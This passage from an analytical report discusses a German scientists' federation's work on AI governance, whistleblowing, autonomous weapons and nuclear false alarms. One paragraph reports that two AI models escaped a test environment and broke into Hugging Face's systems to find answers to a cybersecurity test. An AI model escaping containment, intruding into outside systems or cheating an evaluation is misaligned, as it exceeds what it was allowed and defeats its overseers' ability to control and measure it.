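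The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, secrecy gives defenders only months to prepare, and a state archive could open its files after, say, two years without giving attackers much they could not already download. Until then, the archive would be an attractive target for thieves. Releasing the training data would be a problem even after two years, because they contain private and copyrighted material.

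Giving inspectors immediate access and the public delayed access would meet most of the study group's aims. The paper's phrase "in the long term" leaves room for a delay, though the paper does not propose one. The AI Act already distinguishes between regulators and the public to some extent. Developers of general-purpose models must give regulators technical documentation on request, but they only have to publish a summary of the training content.

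### The Whistleblower Prize

Inspectors will still miss things that only insiders know. From 1999 the federation and the German section of IALANA, an international association of lawyers against nuclear arms, awarded a Whistleblower Prize to people who revealed such things. Eighteen people have received it, according to IALANA and VDW's *Pressespiegel* (2023). In *Arpad Pusztai*, the agricultural biologist Angelika Hilbeck (2023) lists the four criteria that she and her fellow jurors applied. Winners must have revealed serious wrongdoing or danger in their own field of work, gone to outsiders when internal warnings failed, acted mainly in the public interest, and accepted serious risks to their careers or lives.

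Edward Snowden won the prize in 2013 for revealing how American and other Western intelligence services collected masses of emails and telephone data. In *Ansprache zur Preisverleihung an Edward J. Snowden*, Jäckel (2013) connected the award to the history of the atomic bomb, quoting Admiral John Poindexter, a trained nuclear physicist who had called his own surveillance programme a Manhattan Project for the 21st century.

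Brandon Bryant, a former American drone operator, won the Whistleblower Award in 2015. VDW and IALANA's *2015 Whistleblower Award* (2015) recounts how he had revealed that the US base at Ramstein in Germany relayed signals between pilots in America and their drones. He had also contradicted the German government's claim that the Americans could not use mobile phone data from German agencies to locate targets.

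The prize gave its winners recognition but little protection. It came with 3,000 euros in 2013, according to Transparency International (2013), and Snowden could not leave Russia to collect it. It did more for Liv Bode, a biologist who had investigated a suspicion that donated blood plasma contained parts of a virus. Her institute had banned her from speaking and publishing, and lifted the ban only after she won in 2007.

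IALANA and VDW therefore want stronger legal protection. They complain that Germany's 2023 whistleblower act does too little for people who report serious abuses that are not crimes, and that it excludes almost all classified matters. They call for anonymous reporting systems, a ban on dismissal and full compensation. The first complaint matters a great deal for AI, since a company can train a dangerous model without breaking any law. The EU's AI Act extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act, but this doesn't help those who report dangerous work that the act allows.

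The most disputed award went to Gilles-Éric Séralini, a French molecular biologist, in 2015. He had reported three years earlier that rats exposed to a genetically modified maize or to the weedkiller Roundup developed tumours unexpectedly early and often. In a Die Zeit article collected in VDW's *Pressespiegel Whistleblower Preisverleihung 2015* (2015), Ulrich Bahnsen called the study junk science. He wrote that 70 to more than 80 per cent of rats of that strain get tumours anyway, and that Séralini had used ten animals per group when he needed at least 65. Bahnsen has a point about the group size, because at a natural rate of 70 per cent, a group of ten would have seven rats with tumours on average, and chance alone would quite often produce five or nine.

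The journal withdrew the study in 2013 as inconclusive, and another journal republished it in 2014. The Süddeutsche Zeitung also questioned Séralini's motives. He had published a book against genetic engineering at the same time and had done studies for a company that promoted a homeopathic remedy for Roundup.

Gerhard Baisch, a lawyer on the jury, replied that Séralini had run a toxicity study, for which ten animals per group are standard, and not a cancer study. Monsanto, which made both products, had used the same strain of rat. Baisch also pointed out that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had since classed glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, as probably carcinogenic. Loening (2015) also defended the study in *A challenge to scientific integrity*, arguing that its critics had misrepresented published material. But scientists in an EU-funded project fed the same variety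 of maize to rats for two years and reported in 2019 that they had found no adverse effects.

Baisch said that the jury could not decide questions of molecular biology and did not presume to assess Séralini's research. But VDW and IALANA had made a scientific judgment in their press release, which credited Séralini with demonstrating Roundup's "toxic and carcinogenic properties", and Baisch himself added that the main criticisms of the study were mistaken. The jury could have condemned the treatment of Séralini without taking a position on his findings. Hilbeck gives a good reason to do that when she describes how scientists who disagree about a danger can fall outside legal protection and lose their careers.

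Snowden and Bryant disclosed things that their governments already knew, so documents and other witnesses could confirm them, but only further experiments could confirm Séralini's claim. A jury assessing warnings about AI would likewise hear both facts, such as an engineer's report that a company skipped a safety test, and judgements, such as a prediction that a model will escape control. A jury made up mostly of lawyers would struggle to tell a sound judgement from a weak one.

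The organisers last awarded the prize in 2019. The climate scientist Hartmut Graßl, another juror, explained that they had lost essential expertise in checking candidates when the judge Dieter Deiseroth died. In 2023 he said they were thinking of awarding it again.

### A warning from inside the companies

People who warn together are harder to punish than a lone whistleblower. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace that work deliberately. The signatories included Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

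Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a security breach had just alarmed the industry. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

The signatories know their field as well as the Göttingen eighteen knew theirs, but they did not pledge to stop working on anything. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the signatories owned the companies and could just stop, The Next Web reported. The signatories reply that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. This is a fair answer to a demand for a complete halt, since less careful rivals would carry on, but a weaker excuse for doing nothing. OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier-model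 development after the breach, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The letter provides less evidence about whether employees will defy their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, so their staff probably risked little by signing. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, may have risked more. He signed on the day that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A warning that employees published despite opposition from all their companies would be a harder test of the study group's observation about incentives.

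Other critics suspected the big laboratories of wanting rules that would keep competitors out, or asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signatories partly addressed the question about China by asking for an international effort, but they gave no reason to think China would agree. By leaving enforcement to governments, they also came close to the study group's 2018 conclusion, but they asked for tools rather than binding duties. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Competition is a poor excuse for refusing to do so, because a company can help design the mechanisms without first slowing its own work.

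## Military AI and the federation's annual conferences

The federation has no power over AI laboratories or armies, so it has to persuade the people who do. One of its main chances to do so is its annual conference, where study groups present their subjects to politicians, officials and other guests. Members also gather there for the general meeting.

The federation's 2018 annual conference, held a year after the digital study group began, addressed European security, an older concern than AI. The security study group, which had just resumed its work, planned the two-day October conference in Berlin under the title "Security instead of militarisation in Europe". As VDW (2018) explained, Donald Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran, and governments were spending more on arms while arms control declined. The organisers wanted to revive the idea of common security, in which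 rivals protect themselves by taking each other's fears into account.

The federation's October 2019 conference, at the university of applied sciences HTW Berlin, was about digital technology. It contributed to the 2021 compendium by Schmiedchen and colleagues. In November 2025 the federation combined this subject with peace and security in a conference called "Peace and Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" and published a conference report, VDW's *Bericht*.

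The federation's newsletters announce no event called an annual conference in 2026 up to late October, though it may have held one later. The nearest equivalent was a one-day meeting on energy sovereignty in Berlin on 5 October, which the federation organised with the Wuppertal Institute and the German branch of the Association for the Study of Peak Oil and Gas. According to the programme, VDW's *Energiesouveränität* (2026), the speakers were to discuss energy prices, climate policy and what energy dependence means for peace. AI featured in smaller events, including an online discussion in June of the federation's 2025 book and a September event in Bamberg that covered several subjects, advertised in VDW's *Veranstaltungsnewsletter Herbst 2026* (2026).

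### The Berlin conference of November 2025

The federation's board originally wanted the conference of 13 and 14 November 2025 to be a joint meeting on cybersecurity. According to the digital study group's activity report (VDW, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*), that group widened the subject to security-relevant AI and its implications for peace, together with the study groups on European security and peace and on health and social participation. The security group is also the German Pugwash group (Neuneck 2025, *Bericht des Pugwash Beauftragten 2023-2025*).

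Three outside organisations helped. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung) provided the venue. The foundation is close to the Christian Democrats and is named after the chancellor whose nuclear plans the federation's founders had opposed. The German Foundation for Peace Research (Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung) gave 2,800 euros. The third supporter was genua, an IT security company that sells firewalls and encrypted connections to government agencies and belongs to the state-owned Bundesdruckerei group.

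The organisers asked what responsibility the state, industry and science bear for securing peace and freedom in Europe. In its invitation, *Veranstaltungen im Herbst 2025* (VDW, 2025), the federation said it wanted to bring scientific expertise into security decisions and to discuss both the technology's risks and how people could shape it. The eighteen scientists of 1957 had mainly asked what a government should renounce and what they themselves would refuse to do.

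The speakers included Brigadier General Volker Pötzsch of the Defence Ministry and Marco-Alexander Breit of the ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation. Matthias Ochs, who runs genua, and Simon Wunder of Volkswagen also spoke, as did peace and conflict researchers. The computer scientists included Gabi Dreo Rodosek of the Bundeswehr's university in Munich and Hannes Federrath of the University of Hamburg, a former president of the German Informatics Society. The federation also announced Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, as a speaker.

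Participants also met in parallel workshops and then put their proposals to the full conference. The peace research foundation Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung's *Knowledge Transfer on Peace and Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the event but names no particular proposal. It does describe a hope that politicians will listen more closely to scientists, and another that scientists will make their expertise more directly usable for the security sector and help to counter threats. These hopes are rather different, because scientists can warn a ministry and remain its critics, but they take on some of its work when they help it counter threats.

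### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks human targets without a person deciding on each attack. Under Asilomar principle 18, states should avoid an arms race in such weapons. In 2018, Bartosch and colleagues called on governments to go further and build on a proposal that France and Germany had made at the UN talks in Geneva in 2017.

The two governments had suggested a political declaration in which states would affirm that people must make the ultimate decisions about lethal force and keep sufficient control of their weapons. A code of conduct could follow. Neither would have been legally binding, so the proposal was a surprisingly modest starting point for a study group that had criticised the Asilomar principles as unenforceable. The most likely reason for this choice is that the Geneva talks work by consensus, so any large military power can block a treaty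 there.

The federation returned to the subject in the 2021 compendium, where Neuneck wrote the chapter on autonomous weapons. In the title, Neuneck asks whether they are a "new threat and new arms race". Schmiedchen and colleagues put the chapter in the book's section on law, next to liability and technical standards.

Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, a paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, that the Bundeswehr must use AI actively and develop it with industry, both to deter an attack and to fight a modern war if deterrence fails. They see considerable gaps in what the Bundeswehr can do on the digital battlefield, and want a change of mindset, faster planning and procurement, and digital sovereignty. The paper grew out of a separate workshop in autumn 2025, which the foundation says brought together more than 50 experts.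 The foundation also says that AI can help protect the population and critical infrastructure.

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence for this view. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish its attack alone still works after the link is lost. An army that gave up this ability while its opponent kept it would be at a disadvantage. Governments at war have so far worried more about defeat than about losing control of their weapons. This is a problem for Bartosch and colleagues, who expected states to agree once each had concluded that it could not safely control such weapons.

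But the argument from jamming doesn't justify every use of autonomy. It is strongest for drones that attack tanks and for guns that shoot down missiles, since software can recognise those targets fairly reliably and often has only seconds to do so. It is much weaker for attacks on people, where a weapon would have to distinguish a soldier from a civilian, or from a soldier trying to surrender. A government could therefore accept most of the proposals in the Adenauer Foundation's paper and still support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in the narrow sense.

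Verification seems to me the harder obstacle for supporters of a ban.

An inspector can count missiles or look for a uranium plant, but a remotely piloted drone may differ from an autonomous one only by a software update. To tell them apart, states would have to rely on records of how each attack happened, which an army at war would be reluctant to hand over.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. An agreement that both accept could resemble the declaration that France and Germany suggested in 2017.

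Even a binding treaty might not cover the way armies already use AI. The CNTR Monitor 2025, by researchers at the Leibniz Institute for Peace and Conflict Research and the universities of Darmstadt and Giessen, examines AI in existing systems rather than long-term doomsday scenarios. AI can already find and select military targets, according to the researchers' announcement on the science news service idw, and they call for new approaches to regulation. If an officer approves each target, the system is not a lethal autonomous weapon. But an officer who has to approve 100 targets in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each, and may confirm whatever the software suggests.

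### How a false alarm could lead to nuclear war

The same problem would be far more dangerous in nuclear command. Karl Hans Bläsius, a computer scientist and member of the digital study group, has long warned of unintended nuclear war. He spoke when the federation and the German Physical Society marked the 70th anniversary of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in July 2025. VDW's *Newsletter 02 2025* (2025) announced his subject as the interplay of nuclear weapons and AI.

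His argument begins with false alarms, which have happened repeatedly. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes much less. Detecting and reporting the launch takes up part of that time. A government that plans to launch its own missiles before the enemy's arrive may have only a few minutes to decide, and faster weapons would shorten that time further.

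Time pressure makes AI attractive, because software can combine data from many sensors faster than people can. Bläsius objects that the data are uncertain and incomplete, so the software can also be wrong. Developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on and would have to use simulations. A person would still formally make the decision, but officers could hardly check the software's assessment in the few minutes available, and they would be inclined to believe it if it had usually been right before.

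Deciding how to respond to an alarm is difficult because the right response depends mostly on how likely an attack was beforehand. Sensors can't measure that likelihood, so it requires political judgement. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and almost never misses a real attack. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand, that rises to 91 per cent. Leaders who overestimate their opponent's hostility will therefore be too ready to believe a false alarm.

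AI could also make false alarms rarer. If it cut them to a tenth, an alarm on an ordinary day would have about a 9 per cent chance of being real, so most alarms would still be false. Officers who had hardly ever seen a false alarm might also trust the system too much, so better software helps only if they stay sceptical.

The weakest part of Bläsius's argument is the assumption that leaders must decide within minutes. A country whose missile submarines would survive a first strike can wait to see whether any warheads explode before it retaliates. Governments could remove much of the danger by giving up plans to launch on warning, whatever software they use. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is useful, but it doesn't cover the machine assessments on which a person might base that decision.

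Germany can do less about nuclear risks than about autonomous weapons, because it has no nuclear weapons of its own and other countries run the main early-warning systems. The federation therefore has to reach foreign governments through its international contacts or persuade the German government to press its allies. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The federation reported that its security study group responded by calling for a return to arms control and warning of a new nuclear arms race.

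### Does contact with the security sector cost independence?

In September 2025, two months before the Berlin conference, Neuneck and the federation's office wrote in VDW's *Newsletter 3/2025* that open and free science is incompatible with military research. They complained of growing pressure on German scientists to take part in such research and of a turn away from civil clauses. The same newsletter included an invitation for members to attend a general's talk at a conference supported by a security company.

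These positions are compatible, because talking to the military is different from working for it. The federation has good reasons to talk to officers, because they know how armies use AI and a ministry can easily dismiss a warning that misdescribes this use. Not all soldiers want more weapons, either. Helmut Ganser, a retired brigadier general, spoke at the July symposium alongside Bläsius, and the retired colonel Wolfgang Richter has represented the German Pugwash group at meetings on arms control.

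The partnership with the Adenauer Foundation does not seem to have reconciled the two organisations' views. Four months after the conference, the foundation published the paper urging the Bundeswehr to develop AI with industry. On the other side of the debate, several federation members belong to the Erhard Eppler Circle, a peace-policy group named after a Social Democratic minister. Axel Fersen coordinates the circle and the digital study group's working group on AI and peace, which has recorded three podcasts for both audiences.

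The grant of 2,800 euros is too small to matter much, and it came from a foundation that promotes peace research. The arrangement with genua deserves more attention, since the company paid the entire cost of the 2025 book, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Wir*. The four editors acted for the federation and for genua, and Ochs and Neuneck each wrote a foreword. In November 2025, genua invited authors to a colloquium and gala dinner in Munich to mark the publication.

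General Rainer Simon and Thomas Purper of the Bundeswehr's cyber command also wrote for the book, as did Heiko Borchert of the Defense AI Observatory at the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg. Other contributors include 19 members of the study group and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin. One chapter covers AI and nuclear weapons.

None of this shows that genua changed what anybody wrote. According to the study group, the board had asked for a conference on cybersecurity, not the company. Alexander von Gernler, one of the book's editors, had already written for the 2021 compendium. The book is free to download, so critics can compare its military chapters with the federation's earlier positions. Showing influence would require more specific evidence, such as a contract that let genua reject chapters or a case where the editors removed an author's criticism.

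Still, a sponsor that helps edit a book can influence it without changing a sentence, by helping to choose the subjects and authors. A company that sells IT security benefits when governments treat AI as a problem of secure systems, and gains little when they consider doing without a technology. In 2018 the study group itself objected that the people on the Asilomar conference's programme committee had a professional interest in AI. By that standard, readers may fairly ask why a company with a commercial interest both paid for the federation's book and helped edit it.

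The objection applies more to this arrangement than to contact with the security sector in general. The federation could keep inviting generals but find several sponsors for its next book, publish the sponsorship terms and choose editors who do not represent a sponsor.

### Reach and effect

By December 2025 the digital study group had 39 members and had set up six working groups because of its growth. It reported that 293,000 people had downloaded the book in about ten weeks. That is a very large number for a German-language book on AI, but it may be a count of chapter downloads rather than people. Publishers often count each chapter separately, and this book has at least 27. If Springer did so and every reader downloaded every chapter, the figure would represent fewer than 11,000 readers.

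The group has also produced 13 podcasts about the book and presented it at a software congress that usually draws more than 1,000 people. In 2026 the Federal Agency for Civic Education recognised the federation as a provider of political education, a status that only about 120 organisations hold. This work helps the federation reach people, but its approach also depends on politicians acting on what they hear. The eighteen scientists of 1957 reached most of the country but did little to change government policy.

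Better evidence of an effect would be a parliamentary paper that cites the federation, a ministry that changes a plan after its advice, or press coverage that puts one of its proposals on the political agenda. The study group's report for 2025 mentions no such case. The group would probably have included one in a report on its successes, although officials often use advice without naming its source. Pötzsch and Breit's presence in Berlin shows that the federation has access to two ministries, but not that either ministry changed its position.

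Germany's support for rules on autonomous weapons is also weak evidence of the federation's influence. Germany and France made their proposal before the federation endorsed it, and many governments and campaign groups had been calling for such rules for years.
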